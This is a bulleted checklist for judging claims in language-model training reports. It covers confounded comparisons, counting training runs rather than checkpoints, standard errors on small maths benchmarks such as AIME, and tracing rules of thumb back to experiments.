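- Write down everything that changed between the two numbers in a comparison. If several things changed, the result is evidence for all of them together.
- Count training runs, not test scores. Ten checkpoints from one run are still one run.
- For a score $p$ on $n$ test items, calculate $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, then combine the errors of the two scores as in the Rufus-Air example. Be especially careful with small maths tests. On AIME's 30 problems, one problem is worth 3.3 points, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that scores on small maths tests varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points when only the evaluation seed changed.
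- Look for a checkpoint that appears in two tables. The finished Rufus-Air model scores 90.0 on AIME 2025 in one evaluation and 88.3 in another, which gives a rough idea of the measurement noise.
- Check whether the developers watched the test during training, and whether the model that judged the test also labelled the preference pairs.
- Follow the citations for a rule of thumb until they reach an experiment. If they lead only to other recipes, treat the rule as a habit.
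- Before borrowing a single setting, compare the starting model, data and learning rate with those in the report.
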